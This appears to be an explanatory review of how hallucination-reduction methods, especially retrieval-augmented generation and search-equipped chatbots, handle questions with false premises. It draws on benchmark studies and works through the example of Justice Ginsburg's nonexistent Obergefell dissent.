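# Methods for reducing hallucination in language models, and what they do with questions that rest on a false premise

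## What are hallucinations and false-premise questions?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of a word. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call fluent but false output hallucination. Examples include a court case that never existed, a wrong date, and a citation to a source that does not contain the claim. Many researchers now work on reducing hallucination, and most of their methods act on the answer. They give the model documents to answer from, check its output, measure its uncertainty, or train it on better answers. But a question can contain a mistake too. If someone asks why a judge dissented from a ruling that the judge supported, no explanation of the dissent can be right.

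### Hallucination, factuality and groundedness

In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition involves two standards, factuality and groundedness. A model's statement is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world, and grounded if the sources that the model received or cites support it.

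An answer can be factual without being grounded. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI research tools for lawyers, gives the example of a tool that is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and answers that it does, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is true, since the Supreme Court recognised the right in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, but *Miranda* is a 1966 case about police questioning and doesn't support the statement. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, just as they count a false statement.

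An answer can also have a source and still be false. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, answered one of Magesh and colleagues' questions by relying on a real decision, still in force, that described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer was false because the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Magesh and colleagues would not call it grounded, because they reserve the word for support from governing law, but computer scientists usually ask only whether the answer follows the document. In that looser sense, an answer that repeats a question's false premise is grounded if it follows a document that makes the same mistake.

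Researchers do not agree on the definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers on text models from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues argue for a narrow definition, in which a hallucination is a confident wrong answer and a reply of "I don't know" is not a hallucination. Excluding such replies is easy to accept, because an abstention, meaning a response that declines to answer, states nothing false. Limiting hallucination to confident errors is less useful for false premises, because a model can hedge its whole explanation and still leave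 the premise uncorrected. The broader definition in Alansari and Luqman also covers hedged falsehoods.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even broader definition, which includes text that is inconsistent with the user's instructions. This could count a needed correction as a hallucination. If a user asks why something happened and the model replies that it never happened, the model hasn't given the reason the user asked for. A definition limited to false or unsupported text avoids this problem.

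### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Pragmatic Presuppositions* (1974), treated it as an attitude of the speaker. Roughly, the speaker assumes a proposition, assumes that the listener does too, and assumes that the listener recognises both assumptions. Philosophers and linguists call these shared assumptions the common ground of a conversation. A false-premise question has at least one false presupposition, while a sound question's presuppositions are all true.

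Linguists identify presuppositions by negating a sentence and checking which assumptions remain. "The judge stopped smoking" and "The judge did not stop smoking" both presuppose that the judge used to smoke. Why-questions behave differently because the negation falls inside the presupposed clause. "Why did X happen?" presupposes that X happened, while "Why didn't X happen?" presupposes that it did not, so at most one of these premises can be true. If a model gives a reason in reply to both questions, at least one of its answers is false, and an observer can tell this without knowing anything about X.

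Speakers often presuppose things their listeners don't already know. If a colleague mentions that her brother is moving to Leeds, nobody stops her to establish that she has a brother. David Lewis (1979) called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. When someone says something that requires a presupposition that is not yet in place, the presupposition comes into place, within certain limits and as long as nobody objects. Conversation would be very slow without accommodation, but it also lets in false premises. If someone asks why the judge dissented when the judge did not, and the reply explains why, nobody has objected and the dissent becomes part of the common ground.

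People miss false premises even when they know the facts that contradict them. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues borrow the term for any error that a model makes on one wording of a question and avoids on another with the same meaning. The Moses error is not quite accommodation in Lewis's sense, because the listener who accepts the brother in Leeds learns something new, whereas the person who says "two" overlooks a conflict with something they already know. A model could fail in either way. A model that lacks the relevant fact has to be given it, but more facts may not help one that has the fact and does not use it.

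False-premise questions are common, and models often fail to challenge them. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a benchmark built from real Reddit posts, rest on a false presupposition. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that models that write out intermediate reasoning still failed to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions.

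### Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?

Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that answers from a database of legal guides, why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell v. Hodges. The question rests on a false premise, because Ginsburg joined Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case. They tried this question before building their test set, so their error rates don't include it.

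The question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" falsely presupposes that she dissented. It also presupposes that there was a case of that name and that Ginsburg took part in it, which are both true. "Why didn't Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" shares those two presuppositions and is a sound question. "Did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" is also sound, since it asks whether she dissented instead of assuming it.

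A direct answer to q has the form "p because r", where r is some reason. A sentence of that form is true only if p is true, r is true, and r really is the reason for p. With p false, every choice of r yields a false sentence. So a method that generates many candidate answers and picks the best supported one, or the one the model is surest of, picks from a set with no true member, as long as all the candidates have this form. (Not every false-premise question is so strict. "None" is a true direct answer to the one about Moses.)

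A model can respond to q in at least four ways.

| Response | Example | Contains a false statement? | Shows the asker that p is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept p | "She dissented because she wanted state legislatures to decide." | Yes | No |
| Abstain | "I could not find an answer to that." | No | No |
| Correct p | "She did not dissent. She joined Justice Kennedy's majority opinion." | No | Yes |
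| Give true facts without flagging p | "The dissenting opinions argued that voters and legislatures should decide." | No | No |

The example in the last row is true, and a tool could properly cite the dissenting opinions for it, so it passes on both factuality and groundedness. The definitions above that require falsehood or missing support would therefore not count it as a hallucination, but the asker will very likely come away thinking that Ginsburg shared the dissenters' view.

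An abstention can also accept the false premise, as "I don't know why she dissented" does when she didn't dissent. An abstention that avoids this still leaves the asker's false belief uncorrected, though it doesn't add a made-up reason. How much credit it gets depends on the grader. For Magesh and colleagues, the ideal reply to a false-premise question points out that the assumption may be wrong and cites a case for the opposite proposition. They also mark a refusal as correct if it mentions that the tool found no pertinent sources, but only on these questions. Elsewhere in their test, a refusal counts as an incomplete answer. Other graders could reasonably be stricter, which would lower a tool's score on false-premise questions without any change in its behaviour.

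Premise correction means responding that the presupposition is false and, where possible, stating what is true. The need for it is clearest when q is compared with a question about a real dissenter, such as "Why did Chief Justice Roberts dissent in *Obergefell*?" A model may answer that question correctly, by saying that in his view the Constitution left the definition of marriage to the democratic process, or incorrectly, for example by claiming that he thought the couples had filed their case too late. Most work on hallucination is concerned with this kind of error, where a right answer exists. A search could find Roberts's opinion, or a check against it could expose the claim about late filing. The Ginsburg question has no right answer as put, because she did not dissent. Replacing one reason with another would not fix the response, so the model has to address the premise instead.

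A method that gets models to do this can also lead them to make false challenges, which dispute a presupposition that is true. Replying that Roberts did not dissent would be a false challenge. A model that disputed everything would score perfectly on false premises but be useless for ordinary questions, so the correction rate on questions like q is of little use without the rate of false challenges on questions like the one about Roberts.

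Magesh and colleagues use the term "contrafactual bias" for the tendency of chat systems to assume that a false premise is true, and they consider it a particular risk for people who go to court without a lawyer. That seems right, because a lawyer who half-remembers *Obergefell* may be surprised by an account of Ginsburg's nonexistent dissent and look it up, while someone who has never read a court opinion would have no reason to check.

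### Where the methods act

Methods for reducing hallucination fall into four families. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents that match the question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Answer checking takes a finished draft, often splits it into single statements, and tests each one against outside sources or further answers from the same model. Uncertainty estimation looks for signs that the model is uncertain, using the probabilities of its words, disagreement between repeated answers, or the network's internal activations. Training changes the model itself so that it states fewer falsehoods or declines to answer more readily.

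Surveys classify these methods differently. Alansari and Luqman sort methods for detecting hallucinations into five categories (retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning and self-consistency) and methods for mitigating them into four (prompting, retrieval, reasoning, and changes to the model's training or its way of choosing words). None of the four mitigation categories is aimed at checking whether a question's premise is true, though a few methods within them do work on the question itself. One detects a query in a language the model handles poorly and translates it into one it handles better, which changes the wording but keeps the premise. Chain-of-question prompting breaks a complex question into sub-questions and requires a retrieved source for each step. It would expose the false premise if one of the sub-questions happened to be "Did Ginsburg dissent?", but nothing in the survey's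 description ensures that it will be. Chain-of-note prompting has the model write short notes on each retrieved document and reply "unknown" when the documents lack the relevant details. That reply is abstention, the second row of the table, and the method raised the rejection rate on out-of-scope questions by 10.5%.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) organizes the field by the stage at which a hallucination arises (data, training or use) and compares 21 techniques for mitigating or preventing it. Its list of causes includes "input conflicts", meaning inconsistent or ambiguous prompts, which are related to false-premise questions. The remedies it matches to that cause mostly act on the output rather than the prompt. Self-reflection has the model review its own response, and what the paper calls intervention steers the output as the model produces it.

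Two entries in their list, adversarial training and prompt engineering, might be exceptions. Adversarial training exposes a model to counterfactual or misleading prompts so that it learns to withstand them, and those prompts could in principle include q. But the 89.3% accuracy under attack that they report comes from MNIST and CIFAR10, which are collections of small images, and they concede that the robustness may not carry over fully to language. They credit prompt engineering with an AUC of 0.927 on a dataset called Concept-7. An AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation, so the method behind that number classifies something, possibly inputs. However, their description mentions only prompts that tell a model to answer when it is sure, to give evidence, or to review its reasoning.

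Both surveys use false-premise questions as examples of hallucination. Alansari and Luqman illustrate fabrication with a model that names "Sarah Collins in 2022" as the first person to travel to Mars, which they classify as a claim that nobody can verify. Lamba and colleagues describe a model that gives a population figure for Atlantis, which they classify as extrapolation beyond the training data. Those labels describe the answers fairly, but neither indicates that the question itself was faulty. A reader looking for a remedy under either label would find ways to make the model better informed about Mars or Atlantis.

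At least one scheme for classifying hallucinations takes into account whether the prompt is factually correct. The scheme, from Rawte and colleagues (2023), distinguishes, among other things, hallucinations that distort a factually correct prompt from those that elaborate on a factually incorrect one. An answer that accepts a false premise fits the second description. *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a 2025 study of document-based queries, used the scheme to code the answers of AI tools sentence by sentence. The scheme classifies errors but doesn't include a method for preventing them.

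Some researchers have studied false premises, although a reader of the surveys might conclude that nobody has. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite three 2023 papers on false or questionable assumptions in questions, and they note that even models trained for the task have difficulty identifying and refuting these reliably. Lamba and colleagues analyzed only 30 of 157 candidate papers, and a sample that small can easily miss a line of work.

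## How does retrieval-augmented generation treat the question it is given?

A basic retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system uses the question twice, first to search for documents and then as part of the text from which the model writes its answer. Both times it uses the asker's wording, including any assumptions in the question. If someone asks "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?", both the search and the model's input therefore contain the false premise that she dissented. Whether the answer corrects that premise depends on which documents the search returns and how the model uses them.

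### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system uses a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the question. The system scores each passage by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results, so a passage scores high if its vector is similar to the question's. It keeps the k highest-scoring passages (5 or 10 in training) and joins each one to the question. A language model then writes an answer from the combined text.

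Let x be the question, z a passage, y an answer and P a probability. The system then computes

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k passages.

The factor P(z | x) is the weight given to passage z for question x, and it grows with the similarity score. It depends on the question only through the question's vector. "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" and "Did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" share nearly all their words and will probably get similar vectors, so the search will treat them much alike, although the first presupposes that she dissented and the second asks whether she did.

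The factor P(y | x, z) is the probability that the model writes the answer y given both the question and the passage. Here the question enters word for word, so the model could detect a conflict between the question and the passage, and a correction can get a high probability. But the formula has no separate term for the probability that p is true, so any check of the premise has to happen inside the language model while it writes. Lewis and colleagues trained the system for question answering on pairs of questions and answers, and they built the search component on one that others had trained to find passages containing answers. The training therefore covers finding answers much more than rejecting questions.

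The weights also affect whether the model corrects the premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search returns two passages for q. One describes the dissents, has a weight of 0.8, and leads the model to correct the premise with probability 0.1. The other lists Ginsburg with the majority, has a weight of 0.2, and leads to a correction with probability 0.9. The overall probability of a correction is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The second passage could show that the premise is false, but it gets little weight because it matches the question's wording less closely.

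Many later systems don't average in this way. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces the change to Fusion-in-Decoder, a 2021 system that feeds all the passages to the model together. The model can then compare them, and a single passage that clearly contradicts the premise could outweigh several pages about the dissents, as long as it is among the top k.

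### What retrieval adds on sound and on false-premise questions

Retrieval reduces invented facts because the model can easily copy the right names and dates when the retrieved passages contain them, instead of producing them all from memory. Lewis and colleagues had evaluators compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one by a similar model without it. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%.

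Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, measured the gain with newer models. They generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source, and made 200 of them false-premise questions by changing a detail such as a surname, date, country or quantity. One asks which geological formation in Peru contains the fossils of a certain species. The models answered each question once from memory and once with five retrieved documents. The prompt encouraged them to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. Its sound questions are those that take a single step to answer.

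| Model | Sound, from memory | Sound, with documents | False premise, from memory | False premise, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4 | 83.5 | 24 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 81 | 8 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.3 | 82.5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.1 | 80.6 | 10 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.4 | 80.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9 | 78.5 | 39.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7.7 | 73.5 | 31 | 20.5 |
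| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 75.2 | 12.2 | 5 |

On sound questions, every model at least doubled its score and ended above 70%. On false-premise questions, four models improved and four got worse, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gained more than three points. The drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout are hard to interpret because Do and colleagues found that both models tended to label any question as having a false premise, which raises the score on false-premise questions but also produces many false challenges. That problem doesn't apply to the drops for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.3-70B. All eight models came out in 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

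Do and colleagues scored how near the top the search ranked the relevant documents, with 100 as a perfect score. It got 59.2 on false-premise questions and 64.5 on sound single-step ones. That gap is small compared with the one in the answers, so the search was not the main obstacle. Most models received the evidence about as often for both kinds of question but made much less use of it when the premise was false. The search gap may be small partly because a question with one altered detail still matches its source document in every other respect. People who misremember something may get several details wrong, which would make the search less accurate.

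### When a passage contradicts the premise

Suppose a RAG system uses q to search legal and news pages. The words "Ginsburg", "dissent" and "*Obergefell*" will dominate the match. The results will probably include pages about the case and its dissents, and perhaps pages about Ginsburg's well-known dissents in other cases, such as *Shelby County v. Holder*. Using the question as the search query is an ordinary choice. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did the same to collect web pages for the 4,409 questions in *CRAG*, a benchmark for RAG systems. They estimated that the top five pages contained the needed fact for about 69% of the questions, and the top 50 for 85%.

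A passage contradicts p outright if it lists Ginsburg among the justices who joined Kennedy's opinion. A passage that names the four dissenters (Roberts, Scalia, Thomas and Alito) also contradicts p, but only if the reader assumes the list is complete.

Retrieval can help some models correct a false premise that they would not have corrected from memory, by giving them a passage that contradicts it. Do and colleagues looked separately at the false-premise questions that a model had got wrong on its own and for which the search found the right documents. With those documents, GPT-5 recognised 46.3% of the false premises, GPT-5 mini recognised 35.7%, and GPT-4.1 mini recognised none.

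The 46.3% figure probably overstates how much the right documents contributed, because GPT-5 also recognised 36.5% of the premises it had missed on its own when the search did *not* find all the right documents. Other documents may have contradicted these premises, or GPT-5 may just have answered differently the second time, since every result comes from a single run. To be correct in this test, a response only has to say that the premise is false, without giving the true detail. CRAG is similar in this respect. *Honest AI* (2024), by a team that entered the competition based on CRAG, gives "invalid question" as the expected answer to a question about Taylor Swift's nonexistent rap album.

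Retrieved documents can also stop a model from recognising a false premise that it had recognised from memory. After reading the right documents, GPT-5 still recognised 85.2% of the false premises it had recognised from memory. For gpt-oss-120b the figure was 35.7%. Do and colleagues suggest that seeing documents biases a model towards attempting an answer. The groups are small (GPT-5 recognised only about 48 of the 200 premises from memory), so the exact percentages don't mean much, but a drop as large as gpt-oss-120b's is worrying when the documents contain the evidence against the premise.

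Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) found much better results in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They tested RAG systems on requests that a language model had written from the systems' own documents. In their comparison of three language models, 73% to 94% of responses to requests with false presuppositions were acceptable. One such request was for the date and time of the first Disney Resort in Georgia.

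Two differences probably explain much of the gap. First, Peng and colleagues tested whether systems reject requests appropriately, which is easier than recognising the specific mistake. Second, documents about Disney won't mention a resort in Georgia, so a system finds nothing to answer with, whereas a question that is right except for one date leads to a document that appears to contain the answer. Peng and colleagues also compared RAG systems only with each other, not with the same models without retrieval, so their high rates don't show that retrieval helped.

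### When the passages are silent or seem to fit

The search may return only passages that don't address p, such as pages about how states changed their marriage laws after the ruling. This is weak evidence that p is false. People rarely write down what did not happen, so passages usually don't address false premises, but five passages also leave out most true facts.

Suppose a system gets 1,000 questions and a quarter of them have a false premise, as in CREPE. Suppose also that the retrieved passages neither support nor contradict 90% of the false premises and 60% of the true ones (both figures are invented). That leaves 225 false premises and 450 true ones unaddressed, so a system that disputed every unaddressed premise would be wrong two times out of three. An omission is stronger evidence against a premise when the source would be expected to mention the fact. If an official summary of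 the decision lists every justice who wrote or joined a dissent and leaves Ginsburg out, the omission is as strong as a statement that she did not dissent.

The same issue came up in early research on presuppositions. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) used a single Wikipedia article to determine whether a question's presupposition had failed. *CREPE* (2022), which introduced the benchmark of that name, objects that most presuppositions that can't be verified in a given document are not false given what is known more generally. If the retrieved passages don't mention Ginsburg's vote, a careful reply to q would be that they don't show how she voted.

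Passages that seem to fit p are more dangerous. Roberts's dissent gives reasons for dissenting in *Obergefell*, and an article on *Shelby County* gives Ginsburg's reasons for dissenting in that case. A model could combine either passage with the question and produce a fluent explanation. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) cites findings that models struggle more with unanswerable questions when the context contains a candidate of the expected type, such as a date for a "when" question. For q, any justice's reason for dissenting is such a candidate.

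The worst page to retrieve would be one that contains the asker's mistake, because the model could then cite a real source for it.

### Sufficient context and the readiness to answer

If the retrieved passages don't contain an answer, the model should abstain. Several studies have found that adding documents makes models less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

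Retrieval can make a model abstain less, but the extra answers are often wrong. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo gave no answer to 53% of questions when working from memory and 26.3% when given web pages and a database. Correct answers rose by 10.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 16.6. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a larger increase in wrong answers, from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

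The effect also depends on what the search finds. Do and colleagues observed that two models refused less often as the number of documents grew, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. But all eight models they tested declined to answer more often when the search missed a relevant document than when it found everything. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 1.8% to 26.5%. Models seem to notice when documents are no use, which offers some protection when the passages don't mention p, but much less when they seem to fit it.

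Joren and colleagues propose checking whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. They define a context as sufficient if its information allows some plausible answer. The answer only has to be of the right type, so an answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. It need not be true, because a system in use has no answer key to compare it with. Given this definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced labels that matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

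The definition gives odd results for q. A plausible answer would presumably have to be a reason for Ginsburg's dissent, so an article that wrongly supplies one would make the context sufficient. The list of justices who joined Kennedy's opinion shows that she did not dissent, but it gives no reason for a dissent, so it would be as insufficient as a page about marriage licences. A grader could accept "she did not dissent" as a plausible answer, but the definition doesn't require it. Joren and colleagues did not have to settle this, because they left out the false-premise questions in FreshQA, one of their three datasets.

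They also advise against abstaining every time the context is insufficient, since the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Their method combines the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own confidence and abstains when the combined score is below a chosen threshold. For some models, this raised accuracy on the questions they answered by 2–10%. The method can at best abstain on q.

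More recent work on sufficiency also looks for information that would answer the question, without checking whether p is true. SURE-RAG, as described in *CLADE* (2026), checks whether the context suffices before answering. *CLADE* itself deals with passages that narrow down an answer without settling it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* aims to detect gaps before the answering model runs, partly to avoid wasting resources on a bad answer.

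Telling the model to abstain is simpler, and it works in some cases. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models by Setiawan (2026), in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and its own results agree. The instruction can also be too strict. Peng and colleagues tried three prompts on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. A moderately strict prompt raised acceptable responses to six kinds of unanswerable request from 61.7% to 85.8%, but lowered correct answers to ordinary questions from 49% to 44%. The strictest prompt gained another two points on the unanswerable requests but cut correct answers to 16%.

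### Rewriting, self-critique and search agents

Other refinements change how the system searches. Query rewriting rewords the question in a way that may find better documents. With HyDE, the model first writes an imaginary document that answers the question, and the system then searches for real documents similar to it. For q, the imaginary document would probably explain why Ginsburg dissented, so the search would favour pages about dissents even more. Multi-step rewriting breaks a question into simpler ones and, like chain-of-question prompting, would expose p only by chance. By contrast, the premise checker in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) lists a question's presuppositions and labels each one true or false.

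Peng and colleagues tested both kinds of rewriting. Among the configurations they highlight, those with the highest rates of acceptable responses did not need either. But the configurations also differed in other components, and the rates cover all six kinds of request, so the result is only weak evidence about false premises.

Self-critique has the model grade the passages or its own draft. Self-RAG, a 2023 method by Asai and colleagues, trains a model to judge whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant and supports the draft, and how useful the answer is. None of these judgments is about p, but the judgment of support could still help indirectly. A draft explaining Ginsburg's dissent should get a low grade if no passage says that she dissented, but it will get a high one if a passage repeats the mistake. *CLADE* also mentions a 2024 method that scores the retrieved documents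 and starts a new search when support is weak. For q, support for any reason should be weak, so the system would search again and could find the list of who joined which opinion or a page with the same error.

A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) cites two examples: Search-o1, which gives a reasoning model access to search, and S2G-RAG, which judges between rounds whether the evidence is sufficient and what is missing. An agent has a better chance of correcting p than a system that searches only once. It might look up how each justice voted in *Obergefell* before looking for Ginsburg's reasons, and find that she joined the majority. But nothing requires it to check the votes first. If it assumes p is true, it will search for her reasons for dissenting, which don't exist, until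 it gives up, settles for a passage that seems to fit, or reconsiders p.

Complete commercial systems, which combine search engines with stronger models, seem to handle false premises better than simple pipelines. Yang and colleagues found a marked improvement in five of them, but these systems had access to different documents. Humans also graded their answers, whereas language models graded those of the simple pipelines.

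## What do search-equipped products do with false premises?

People usually use language models through products, in which a company has combined a model with a search engine, ranking rules and instructions that it may not publish. Outsiders can't inspect most of these parts, so researchers and journalists have tested news chatbots, legal research tools and Google's search summaries by asking questions and reading the replies. The replies range from well-sourced corrections to confidently stated nonsense, partly because the tests used very different kinds of false premise.

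### Chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots that could search the web on events that the BBC had typically reported within the previous day. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they used one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, to write 150 questions a day from new BBC articles, 25 for each of six regional services in six languages, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five answer options. One asked what had cut short the first launch rehearsal for NASA's Artemis II mission (a hydrogen leak). The models' training data ended before these events, so without search, a chatbot had to guess or rely on background knowledge.

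Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of these sound questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0% correctly. Much of this accuracy came from search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off for the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The answer options also helped. On one day's questions in April, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them.

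For the false-premise test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote versions of the US and Canada questions with one wrong detail in each. One asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Another asked about the make-up of the group of six who survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, when the article described the nine people who had died. Both questions included the tempting wrong answer (53%, or the description of the dead) among the options. The altered questions also had a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer".

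Suzgun and colleagues asked each of four chatbots 100 altered questions, spread over four days. They left out GPT-4o mini because it scored low on sound questions, and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the altered ones. The four chatbots correctly answered 88% to 96% of the sound questions from those days, but 19% to 70% of the altered ones. GPT-5 scored lowest on the altered questions, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing, with daily scores of 12% to 28%.

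### Flagging the mistake and choosing the right option

Suzgun and colleagues separately measured how often the chatbots challenged the false premise, which these scores don't show. They checked whether the chatbot's written reasoning explicitly flagged or corrected the wrong detail. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false premise | Chose the correct option |
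|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

Claude flagged the mistake in 78 questions but chose the correct option in 46, so in at least 32 questions it flagged the mistake and still got the answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in at least 25. Grok 4, by contrast, answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging anything.

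Suzgun and colleagues say Claude got this result because it identified the mistake but then failed to find the correct alternative, or picked a wrong option anyway. The format makes this easy. Suppose a chatbot points out that the asker has confused the survivors of the avalanche with the victims, then chooses the option that describes the victims because that is probably what the asker wanted to know. It would get credit for detection but not for accuracy, even though the same reply would be a good premise correction in an ordinary conversation.

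Some wrong choices may also be slips. On one sound question, GPT-5's explanation placed India's foreign intelligence service in the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, but its final answer was A. Problems with the form of the answer made up 9.2% of errors on the sound questions.

Grok 4's result is harder to explain because Suzgun and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In the main text, a response is correct if it either rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts despite it. They therefore suggest that Grok 4's search often found the right information even when the model did not detect the mistake. But in the abstract and a figure caption, they equate accuracy on these questions with the abstention rate, which would give no credit for recovering the facts.

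They print only one altered question with its answer key, and it fits the stricter description. The question states that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and asks for his birth name. The man who died was his father, the civil-rights leader, who was born Jesse Louis Burns. That name was option D, but the key accepts only option F, "None of the above", so a chatbot that worked out whom the asker meant and gave his birth name would have been marked wrong.

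The printed examples suggest but don't prove that the sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", was always the right answer. If it was, Grok 4's 70% is the share of questions on which it chose that option. It could have done so to abstain, without recognising or correcting any mistake in the question. For example, a search for the Heritage Foundation's percentage would find no such figure, which would make that option the natural choice.

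The sound questions had no sixth option, so the test doesn't measure how often Grok 4 would have declined to answer a question whose premises were true. A program that always chose that option would score 100% on the altered questions. Grok 4's lead over Gemini 3 Pro could therefore come from better search, a greater readiness to abstain, or both.

The detection column is more informative about premise correction. GPT-5 still did badly on this measure, accepting the false premise in 64% of questions, compared with the 81% in which it chose a wrong option. However, the measure counts corrections in the written reasoning, and a product might show its users only the final answer.

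A reply can accept a false premise without stating anything false. On the Jackson question, GPT-5 replied, "The birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", and cited Wikipedia. Suzgun and colleagues present this as an example of a chatbot incorporating a false premise, but the sentence is true and doesn't mention a death. Unlike a reason for Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Obergefell*, a person's birth name doesn't depend on the false premise, so the question has a true direct answer. The reply would probably pass a check for factuality or groundedness, but it still fails because it leaves the asker believing that the younger Jackson is dead.

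### What the news test can show about search

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots accept the asker's version of events and then look for material that fits it. They compare this to a model's tendency to agree with its user's opinions. Their data don't show whether searching makes the problem better or worse, because they switched search off only for sound questions. Do and colleagues tested models with and without documents on questions about Wikipedia facts, and found that documents helped GPT-5 reject more false premises but made some other models worse at this.

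The errors on sound questions hint at what might go wrong. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it answered from a source that was on the right topic but had different details. For instance, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, citing a web page, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. An altered question could easily cause the same kind of error, because the original article nearly matches it and contains a detail of the right type, such as the 53%. The chatbot then has to check who published the figure as well as find it.

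Misreading a source was much rarer, at 3.3% of errors. This supports the view of Suzgun and colleagues that better search would do the most to improve accuracy on sound questions. But better search might not fix the altered questions, because a chatbot that finds the original article but doesn't compare it with the question's wording will still attribute the figure to the Heritage Foundation.

The test had only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. The difference between 80% and 78% detection is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between GPT-5 and the other three is too large to attribute to chance. One model produced all the altered questions, in English, using one procedure. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive and warn against reading them as a measure of everyday use. People who misremember the news may make mistakes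 that are easier or harder to spot than these.

The four models, all released in 2025, are also no longer the latest. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 before the test began, and by April Suzgun and colleagues were using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders in their comparison of answer formats. The table is better evidence that a model can answer sound questions accurately and still handle false premises poorly than it is of how any current chatbot behaves.

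### Legal research tools in 2024

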